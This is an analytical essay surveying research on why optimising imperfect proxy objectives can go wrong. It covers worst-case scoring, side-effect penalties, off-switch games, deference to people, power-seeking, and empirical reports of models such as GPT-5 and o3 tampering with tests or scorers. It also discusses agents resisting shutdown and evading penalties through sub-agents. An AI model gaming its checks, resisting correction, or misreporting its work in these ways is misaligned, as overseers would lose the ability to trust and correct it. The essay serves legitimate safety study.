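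Uncertainty about the goal doesn't by itself make a system cautious or correctable. Suppose a system thinks there is a 70% chance that people want A and a 30% chance that they want B. If it maximises expected value, it will act as though it were certain that people want a fixed mixture, 0.7A + 0.3B. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this equivalence assumes the system can't learn anything more about the goal. Designers can therefore make uncertainty affect the system's behaviour either by changing how it weighs its candidate goals or by letting it learn which one is right.

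### Scoring plans by their worst case

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to improve an outpatient clinic. The designers aren't sure what matters most, so they give the system three candidate goals. Scores are relative to leaving the clinic alone.

| Plan | Shorter waits | Healthier patients | Less strain on staff | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
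| Improve the booking system | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open for longer hours | 8 | 7 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Treat only simple cases | 30 | −12 | 3 | 7 | −12 |

An agent that averages the three goals will treat only simple cases, because the large gain from shorter waiting times outweighs the harm to patients. An agent that ranks plans by their worst score will improve the booking system. If the designers' true goal is health, the first agent scores −12 and the second scores 2.

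If the true goal is on the list, the worst-case agent can't do worse than if it did nothing, because the plan it chooses scores at least 0 on every candidate goal. This also holds if the true goal is any weighted average of the candidates, since an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. The designers therefore don't need to know how to weigh the candidates. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a worst-case agent with one candidate goal for each would end up with about 3.32 of both, which is the best possible outcome. If beauty mattered twice as much as happiness, the same choice would still be within 2.5% of the best.

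The guarantee fails if the true goal depends on something missing from the list. Suppose the new booking system would expose patients' medical records. None of the three goals covers privacy, so the agent would go ahead with it. Neth makes this point about sets of proxies, which can all leave out the same feature.

The designers could add more candidate goals, but a plan's worst score can only stay the same or fall as the list gets longer. If they added a goal that gave the booking system a score of −1 because it disrupts familiar routines, the agent would do nothing, which is known as the *paralysis* problem. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, for example if the agent is already flying an aircraft.

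### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tried a version of this idea on language models by training several reward models on the same human judgements, but from different random starting points. The models' scores tend to be similar for ordinary answers and to differ for strange ones, so using the lowest score for each answer discourages strange answers.

Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 using the set-up of Gao and colleagues, and deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. Under best-of-n sampling, cautious ways of combining the scores almost eliminated over-optimisation. Under reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

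Later results were less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in December 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the reward models in an ensemble can make the same mistake. Ensembles did better if their members were pretrained separately, which made their errors less alike, but some shared errors remained. Disagreement between the models can't reveal those shared errors, so this is the problem of the missing goal again.

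The 2026 follow-up to Laidlaw and colleagues' work avoids relying on a handful of models by training an agent for the worst case among all goals that have an assumed correlation with the proxy. This covers far more possible errors than an ensemble does, and the resulting agents had better worst-case scores than agents trained with the χ² penalty. But the designers still have to choose the correlation, and the guarantee depends on how well they choose it.

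### Penalising side effects

A system could also leave the world much as it found it, so that people can correct a bad objective later. Turner and colleagues proposed one way to do this in 2019, called *attainable utility preservation*. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. They then penalise the agent for changing how well it could pursue those goals. In simplified form, the score of an action a is

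R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where R is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve auxiliary goal i, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Gains count as much as losses, so the penalty also discourages the agent from acquiring resources or power that would help with many goals.

For example, a delivery robot might score 10 for driving through a flowerbed and 8 for driving around it. Suppose the first route changes its attainable scores by 3 on average and the second by 0.5. With λ = 1, the totals are 7 and 7.5, so the robot goes around. It drives through the flowers if λ is below 0.8 and stays where it is if λ is above 16. A fairly wide range of penalties works here, but the designers can't determine that range from the proxy.

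Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds and found that it produced cautious but effective behaviour even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. In 2020 they extended it to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects. These results are surprisingly good, given how little information about people the penalty contains.

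The method gives no general guarantee about the true goal, because it measures changes in what the agent could achieve, and an action can harm people without affecting that. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that the agent could also evade the penalty by building a second, unrestricted agent to do the work, as long as the second agent kept the first one's abilities at the level the penalty requires. A strong optimiser would have a reason to look for such a loophole, since the penalty is another measure it can satisfy in an unintended way.

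### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that combines a worst-case rule with help from a mentor, who could be a human. The agent considers many world-models instead of many goals. Each model predicts both what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive, so the models can disagree about what earns reward. At every step, the agent does the following:

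1. It ranks the world-models by how probable they are given its experience, and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fraction β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If this beats its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

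Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent will never be the first to cause a given event. Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model. The number c compares this with the initial probability of a "doom" model, which is identical to the truth until the event happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards.

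The proof relies on the doom model and the true model being indistinguishable until the event happens. The doom model therefore keeps its share of the agent's belief relative to the true model. If β is high enough to include the doom model, causing the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it in advance.

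The pessimism needed can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at first, which would raise w. With w close to 1, a β of 99.999% would be enough.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do it. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent could still outperform people, who very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. They also prove that it beats the mentor in a toy example where heads earns twice as much as tails and the mentor chooses between them at random. But these are improvements on familiar behaviour, which is also what quantilizers were best at.

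Pessimism might also discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose an operator types rewards at a keyboard. One world-model predicts that reward depends on the number typed, and another predicts that it depends on whether the operator is satisfied. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out which is right, while a pessimistic agent would expect little reward from doing so under the second model. Cohen and Hutter stress that they haven't settled the matter.

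The exact agent cannot be computed for any rich set of world-models, and Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments. They cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They also assume that the true world-model is among the candidates. This is a mild assumption for an idealised agent, whose candidates can include every computable model, but for a practical system it could fail in the same way as the hospital's list of goals.

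### The off-switch game

In the designs above, the agent's own calculations make it cautious. *Assistance games* instead give the agent a reason to learn from people while it works. Its objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, which only that person knows, so it treats what the person does as evidence of those preferences.

The off-switch game is a simple example. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

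*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Russell in which a robot called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that U, the value of the booking to Alice, is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

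Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a robot that would otherwise act, the gain is the chance that the action is harmful multiplied by how harmful it would then be on average. In the example, this is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The robot doesn't need a built-in tendency to obey, because a human who switches it off is stopping an action that would be bad by the robot's own objective.

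A robot's incentive to defer to a human depends on how uncertain it is about U and how competent the human is. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for a human who might make the wrong choice. For instance, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies gives it a stronger incentive to wait but reduces the value it can produce. This loss grows with the number of options the robot has.

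Later work relaxed the model's assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that five statistics determine what the robot will do, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone. Uncertainty alone may not be enough in that model.

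### When the signal can be wrong

Neth argues that even a small chance of misunderstanding can remove the incentive to defer. Suppose Rob now thinks that U is between −10 and 90. Booking immediately is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If there is a probability ε that her answer is the opposite of what she really wants, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, the value of asking is

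0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Once ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

Rob might still listen to Alice, but this wouldn't help her much, because he can value the information in her answer without obeying it. With ε at 2%, there is a 16% chance that she wants the hotel even if she says no. She would gain 45 on average if she wants it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so Rob would expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 and make it anyway.

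Rob ignores Alice because it believes that a mistake would do very little harm. If a bad booking left her worse off by 400 on average instead of 5, Rob would ask unless her answers were wrong almost half the time. A robot that recognises a serious risk therefore has a strong reason to defer. The danger comes from a robot that wrongly thinks the risk is small. Neth's example is a robot confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Assistance games were meant to free designers from specifying the right objective, but he argues that they must instead specify the right starting beliefs about human preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

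Neth's other objection is that an agent may prefer not to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, but his theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Correct updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent might reasonably doubt that it will update correctly. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also prefer to avoid information, because it might mislead them.

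This makes it difficult to combine assistance games with worst-case reasoning. In the hotel example, if Alice's answers can ever be wrong, a strict worst-case agent would consider that she might dislike the hotel but say yes by mistake. Asking her would then have a worst-case value slightly below zero, so the agent would do nothing. It would let Alice switch it off but would be of no use to her.

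Neth describes a dilemma for provable safety. Strong assumptions about agents and people give interesting guarantees that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply widely but guarantee very little. He accepts that an agent might defer almost all the time, but he doubts that failures would be extremely rare and notes that a single one could cause a catastrophe. His argument undermines a proof of safety but does not show that safety is impossible. That conclusion would require deference to fail under every design, and his own calculation includes cases where the agent defers.

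### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned everything it can. This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's reply to CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. The argument goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with a range of candidate goals and a theory of how human behaviour depends on the right one.
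2. It watches people, reads what they write and narrows the range.
3. Eventually no further observation would change its beliefs. It then maximises the average of whatever candidates remain, which is a fixed objective.
4. From then on, an attempt to switch it off tells it nothing new, so it has no reason to cooperate.

A sufficiently intelligent agent could foresee this and might resist being switched off from the beginning, so that it could finish learning and then pursue the goal it had inferred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation in their original paper. In their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If a robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

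If the agent has learned the true goal by then, it does not need to defer. Defenders of assistance games can therefore reply that the problem arises only if the agent's starting beliefs were wrong, for example because they ruled out the true goal. The critics think such an error is very likely. The 2022 article illustrates their concern with an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips and wants to know humanity's favourite colour only so that it can make them in that colour.

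More observation can't always correct an agent's starting beliefs about what people want, because the same behaviour can fit different goals. Someone who keeps buying cigarettes might want to smoke, or might want to stop and be failing. The agent needs a theory of human error to tell these apart, and if that theory is wrong, more data can make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

This seems a serious objection to relying on uncertainty as a permanent safeguard. It is weaker against using uncertainty for a limited period, while the agent still has a lot to learn and people can improve its theory of human behaviour. It is also weaker for the worst catastrophes, since an agent could be wrong about many human preferences and still work out, without a subtle theory, that people don't want to die.

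### Changing the proxy during use

Designers could also keep correcting the proxy themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem on missing features appeared earlier, prove that this can reach the best outcome. At each stage, the designers work out how much true value each feature would add if it received one more unit of resources. They then build a proxy from only the features that would add the most and the least, hold everything else constant, and let the system trade one for the other.

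In their website example, suppose the site scores 7 for advertising revenue, 5 for engagement, 5 for diversity of content and 1 for community well-being, a total of 18. The squares of these scores add up to 100, which is the resource limit. Resources spent on well-being now add seven times as much value as resources spent on revenue. Optimising a proxy that adds up these two features, with the others held constant, moves both to 5 and raises the total to 20, the maximum. The earlier theorem does not apply, because the system can't take resources from the features missing from the proxy.

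Neth objects that the designers need to know too much. They have to measure any feature that might become important, even one as elusive as community well-being. They also have to know how each feature affects true value, and hold constant features that they may be unable to observe. If they could do all this, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy. The result also relies on compactness, which Neth rejects as too strong.

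Neth suggests a less demanding approach, in which the designers need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. They optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true value starts to fall, look for a better proxy and begin again. This might never reach the best outcome, and it might not improve on the starting point if the decline begins immediately. But it prevents a small loss from becoming a large one if people notice the decline soon enough and the system lets them stop the optimisation.

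Both conditions can fail. Harm may be delayed or affect something nobody is monitoring. True value might also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the system is doing good. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting a system to accept being switched off is probably easier than building the ideal proxy for every situation.

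*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (October 2025) automates part of this process. Its method trains an agent on a proxy, and people then compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy. The method learns a correction from their answers, adds it to the proxy and repeats these steps. When people prefer the reference policy's behaviour but the proxy gives the agent's behaviour a higher reward, the method is designed to lower the agent's reward instead of raising the reference policy's. This makes sense because maximisers exploit outcomes that the proxy overrates.

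In simulated tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed every alternative. It also needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch, since a proxy that leads to terrible behaviour may need correcting in only a few situations. But the comparisons came from a statistical model of human preferences, so the experiments didn't test whether people would recognise the bad behaviour. The agent also has to demonstrate its behaviour before anyone can correct it, which is harmless in a simulation but could cause irreversible damage in the real world.

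### Whether a cautious objective is only another proxy

A critic can object that every design in this section replaces one imperfect measure with another. The worst score on a list of goals and a reward minus a penalty are both still numbers that the agent maximises. If strong optimisation exposes the flaws in any measure, it will expose the flaws in these. Marklund and colleagues' theorem partly supports the objection. A worst-case score that depends only on outcomes is a consequentialist objective, so under their assumptions it must contain as much information about the true goal as any other objective that performs equally well.

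The best reply is that maximising a proxy can make things worse than doing nothing only if the proxy overrates something. Suppose a cautious objective scores doing nothing correctly and never gives any other plan more than its true value. The plan the agent chooses will then be at least as good as doing nothing, however hard it optimises. The objective could underrate thousands of excellent plans without causing a disaster, which makes it much easier to build than an accurate one. Cross and colleagues' catastrophic proxies are not cautious in this sense, because they give the worst state the highest score.

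The easiest way to make an agent safe without detailed information about what people want is to have its objective give a terrible score to everything unfamiliar, but then the agent gives up good plans and can do hardly anything new. Making the agent useful as well as safe requires that information, because the objective has to score good unfamiliar plans above bad ones.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem also doesn't clearly apply to side-effect penalties or mentors. A penalty compares an action with what would have happened otherwise, and a mentor provides information after the agent has met its environment. Neither is a fixed score that designers assign to outcomes in advance. The theorem therefore can't rule these methods out, though that doesn't make them safe.

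Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, argues that just knowing that Goodhart's law applies should change what an agent does. Suppose an agent knows its proxy M and thinks that the true goal is equally likely to be above or below it by any given amount. The possible errors cancel out, so the agent simply maximises M. But people who worry about Goodhart's law believe, more specifically, that maximising M would be worse than some default policy. An agent that knows this can infer that the proxy overrates the maximising policy, relative to the default, by at least the difference between the two policies' proxy scores.

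For example, a factory might aim to make nails but count straight pieces of metal. If the default policy produces 1,000 pieces and the maximising policy produces a billion, the agent can conclude that the count overstates the maximising policy's value by at least 999,999,000 more than it overstates the default policy's. It will therefore reject the maximising policy. The correction grows as the agent becomes more powerful, because a more powerful agent can achieve a higher proxy score.

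One commenter replied that this information rules out too little. The agent could find a completely different policy that is just as bad and produces almost as many pieces of metal. Without knowing how the proxy's errors are related, it would have no reason to reject that policy. Another commenter objected that knowing about Goodhart's law doesn't tell an agent when to stop. In their example, the true goal is x + 2y, the proxy is x alone, and the world starts at x = 2 and y = 10. If x and y can add up to at most 20, the agent should stop raising x at 10. If they can add up to at most 12, it shouldn't raise x at all, and if there is no limit, it should never stop.

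Armstrong accepts that his argument doesn't produce a good objective by itself, but thinks people know much more about their proxies than just that they're imperfect. Whether that knowledge is enough depends partly on how the proxies fail. If a hospital knows that its waiting-time figures become misleading once staff start turning patients away, it can write that into the objective. If nobody has foreseen how a proxy will fail, the agent needs enough general caution to avoid the failure, and may have to give up many useful plans as a result.

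## The reply that trained systems do not maximise a fixed proxy

The theorems about catastrophe mostly describe an agent that finds the best plan for maximising a proxy. Developers don't build such an agent directly. They train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until it scores well on the proxy. Then they usually freeze the weights and release it. Some critics argue that a system made this way need not maximise its proxy, or anything else. If they are right, the theorems could all be true without describing any system that people make.

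### What reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Textbooks often describe the system as trying to maximise its reward. Alex Turner, who led the work on the side-effect penalty in the previous section, argued in 2022 that this is a mistake. He argued that reward is a signal that changes the network, and that the network need not have reward as a goal or even represent it.

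The simplest training rule shows what he means. When the system takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the weights change by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where θ stands for the weights, α is the learning rate, and π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the action. The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely, and R only sets how far the weights move in that direction. The network doesn't need to receive R as an input, and R has no further effect once training stops.

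Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever in the network produced that behaviour, such as recognising litter and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but training has strengthened its tendency to collect rubbish, so it has no obvious reason to seize the button. Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* only if it reliably prefers the reward to the finished task when it can have only one of them.

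Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for systems that want something else that always accompanied reward in training. Similarly, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but very few people make that their aim.

Learning by trial and error also limits which flaws in a proxy a system will exploit. Suppose a coding system can solve a problem honestly, which works half the time, or edit the test, which always works. If a single adjustable number controls the choice, the log-odds of editing the test grow at a rate proportional to

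p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.5)

where p is the current probability of editing. The rate is about 25 times lower at p = 1% than at p = 50%, and 250,000 times lower if p is one in a million. A maximiser would edit the test immediately, while this system has to stumble on the trick first. With enough training it would still end up editing the test almost every time. Turner's argument is therefore most reassuring about exploits that a system hardly ever tries in training, and much less so about ones it keeps running into.

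The argument also depends on the type of algorithm. Turner was writing about methods that adjust behaviour directly, and he accepts that some idealised planners would maximise reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection seems right for a system that chooses between plans by predicting the reward each would bring.

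Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. As evidence, he cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a model step by step into rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

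### Learning what people mean

A trained system that doesn't pursue reward might pursue something better or something worse. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took the optimistic view in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They call neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every weight, which nobody can do with a human brain. They argue that training would tend to remove a secret plot from a network, since the circuits involved could be used to improve the score instead. They also expect models to absorb human values early in training, because those values appear throughout the text that models learn from.

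Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* disputes the white-box comparison and calls the estimate too low for anyone who has thought about the subject carefully and fairly. The comparison seems to prove less than it first appears to, because developers can read every weight without knowing what the weights do together. Training also removes a hidden aim only if the aim lowers the score, and a system that behaved well during training in order to keep its aim would score as well as an honest one.

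There is more direct evidence for the argument about human values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses Russell's example of a superintelligence that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with only that goal, and asked if it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, saying that the goal was to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad accepts that a hand-coded goal could go badly wrong, but sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely.

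This is a good reply to stories in which disaster comes from a misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that a system will act on what it understands. Suppose that in every training example, people pressed the thumbs-up button exactly when they were happy. A model could come to aim at either happiness or button presses, and understanding both concepts doesn't make it more likely to aim at happiness. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* adds that the reward function is computer code. The algorithm raises whatever number the code produces, and no step in it refers to what the programmer meant.

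### Scoring actions and scoring outcomes

How worrying this is depends on whether the training objective scores outcomes or actions. Most of this dispute concerns consequentialist proxies, which score only outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with *deontological* objectives, which score the actions themselves. Their example is imitation, where a system does well by acting as a human would have.

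Suppose a company wants a system to answer customers' complaints. It could train the system to predict what its best staff would write, or reward it whenever a customer closes a complaint. The rewarded system might learn to explain things better than any member of staff, but it might also learn to make complaining so tedious that customers give up. A system trained to predict staff replies would gain nothing from learning either, because the company's best staff don't do these things.

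An imitator can still do harm. It copies people's mistakes and bad habits, and small errors can lead it into situations where it has no human example to follow. But it has no incentive to look for the strange plans that the theorems about maximisers rely on.

Outcome scoring is both attractive and dangerous because it can favour actions that people would rarely take. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, and players learn from childhood to make such moves only on the third or fourth. Some professionals thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. A 1% quantilizer based on human play would have chosen it at most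 one time in a hundred.

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned only by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for openings of its own, which nobody could have taught it by example. In Go this carries no risk, since the proxy (winning under the rules) is exactly what the designers want. Dharna and colleagues stress that the same process produces the exploits when the proxy is wrong.

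Current language models combine the two methods. Pretraining on human text is imitation, and developers then use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* warns that reinforcement learning and planning tend to produce ruthless agents, but it excludes present language models because imitation still determines most of what they do. If so, imitation makes these models safer than the theorems suggest, but this protection may not last, because developers who want results beyond human ability have to rely more on scoring outcomes.

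### Whether competence requires maximising

A different argument for expecting maximisers does not depend on how systems are trained. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, which leaves it where it started but three pence poorer. A theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, one of which rules out such cycles, it acts as if it were maximising *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. The argument is that very capable systems will presumably avoid guaranteed losses, and so will behave as maximisers.

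Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that this fails. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity, one of the four conditions. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. That may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every certain loss. Company boards operate under strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. On a three-member board, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Boards survive this because a cycle causes a loss only if somebody knows about it and can exploit it, and swindlers usually have easier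 methods. Full consistency also takes a lot of computation, which a system could often put to better use.

He allows a weaker conclusion, that the pressure to be competent pushes AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they meet often. This is plausible, but it gives the limit claim little support because, as he points out, any behaviour maximises some utility function. A program that answers "no" to every question maximises a function that assigns value only to answering "no". The theorems about proxies assume a much more specific kind of system, one that ranks states of the world by a flawed measure and searches widely for the highest-ranked state. We need to know what a system values, and we can't work that out from its consistency alone.

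### Whether such systems would seek power

The case for extinction also relies on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that gaining power, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would help with almost any goal. This thesis underlies premise A2, that a mis-specified goal gives a system an incentive to disrupt its surroundings.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe works only if many AI systems want power so badly, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

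Several theorems are meant to show that AI systems will seek power. The best known, from a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, shows roughly that most reward functions favour keeping options open, which includes not being shut down. Thorstad objects that keeping options open falls far short of seizing control of the world. The proof also assumes almost nothing about the people who design the system. Most possible reward functions may well be dangerous, but designers don't pick one at random, so the theorem mainly shows that they need to choose with some judgement.

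He also complains that the AI systems in these arguments are "very wise, and very foolish" at once. In these arguments, the systems are clever enough to defeat humanity but are modelled as simple reward-learners that don't understand why they shouldn't.

The bank robber comparison works because Thorstad has other values that restrain him, but whether an AI system would have such values is disputed. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* replies that having many goals is no protection if none of them involves people. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Similarly, in Neth's model of happiness and beauty, giving the neglected value a small weight rather than none prevented most of the damage. Thorstad is surely right that a system which slightly overvalues people drinking green tea would be misaligned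 but harmless. But neither side has a way to estimate how often training would leave out concern for people altogether.

The limit claim also concerns a *fixed* proxy, so it matters whether a system would try to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require it to. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. On their view, she never acts irrationally, because by then she no longer wants the wall painted.

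One critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows that her choice will prevent it. In an online discussion of the paper, another commenter traced the disagreement to two ways of valuing the future. Let V₀ be the agent's present goal, Vₜ the goal it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world then. The agent might choose the plan with the highest expected value of

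ΣV₀(sₜ) or ΣVₜ(sₜ)

An agent that uses the first sum judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that uses the second sum would like to swap its goal for one that is very easy to satisfy. Southan replied that the paper doesn't assume that agents maximise satisfaction in this way, and that its target is narrow. He accepts that people might have other reasons to build systems that protect their goals. They probably have good commercial reasons, since an assistant that abandoned a month-long project on the second day would be of little use.

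### Why training might still produce optimisers

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen replied most directly to all these doubts in a 2024 report on the default outcomes of training powerful AI. They argue that difficult, novel work over long periods requires a system that can keep steering towards a result despite obstacles. Such a system can also treat its designers' restrictions as obstacles. This can be dangerous even if the system doesn't maximise its training reward, because training gives designers little control over which result it steers towards.

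*RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* makes a similar argument from incentives. People had to want to land on the Moon and plan for it, and habit alone would not have got them there. If a training method produces systems with no long-term goals, researchers who want that kind of achievement will treat this as a defect and keep working until they fix it.

Such planning could arise if the network learns to search. Thorstad distinguishes *external* optimisation, in which training adjusts the network to score well, from *internal* optimisation, in which the network itself has learned to optimise something. A network that plays chess might memorise good moves, or it might learn to look several moves ahead. Looking ahead works in positions that never came up in training, so training on varied and difficult problems should favour it. The learned search could have a different objective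 from the training proxy, one that nobody specified. Thorstad draws the more hopeful conclusion that such a system would have rich internal representations and reasoning, unlike the simple agents in the theorems.

Training on long tasks adds to the concern. If a system works for a day and gets one reward at the end, the reward strengthens everything that helped, including steps that no human would have taken or approved of. In the earlier coding example, the system had to find the trick of editing the test by chance. A system that reasons about its task before acting can work out the trick instead, so p may never be as low as one in a million.

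These arguments affect how widely the specification theorem applies. Marklund and colleagues state in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but the results apply to a trained system only if it maximises such an objective. They leave open whether models with frozen weights do this, but note a worry that such models might behave as if they did, and call for research into when such models are safe.

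A model with frozen weights can still optimise by writing out several plans, comparing them and acting on the best. Developers can also run it thousands of times and keep the answer that scores highest. However, how hard and how ruthlessly the model searches depends on its training, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given model is close enough to a maximiser for the theorem to apply.

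### What frontier models do

A system that maximised its test score would exploit flaws in the test whenever that helped, look for new ones, and ignore requests to stop unless they affected the score. A system with a learned habit of exploiting tests would be less consistent. It might cheat in familiar ways, respond to the wording of a request, and sometimes cheat when it gained nothing. Experiments so far have found some behaviour of both kinds.

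Marklund and colleagues compare their imaginary power-grid agent, which edits its own safety simulator, with real coding agents that tamper with tests. They cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, who changed the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks drawn from real software projects.

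The rate of cheating depended heavily on the set-up, and fell almost to zero when the researchers hid the tests. On a set of shorter problems, strict instructions to stop and report a faulty test reduced GPT-5's rate to about 1%. A system that maximised only its pass rate would have ignored those instructions, so these results look more like a habit that developers can suppress by saying clearly what they want. The larger software tasks are less reassuring, because the same approach helped much less there.

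In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. The model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that one reason for the difference was that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, instead of making a program run faster as instructed, it found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned that.

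Nobody had to train o3 on that trick. It examined how the scoring worked and found a weakness, which is much closer to pursuing a proxy than repeating a memorised shortcut would be. But it didn't do this every time, whereas a maximiser would have. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, it answered no in all ten trials. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that systems will behave well because they understand people. Unlike the model that refused to give everyone tumours, which was answering a question, o3 was trying to get a score.

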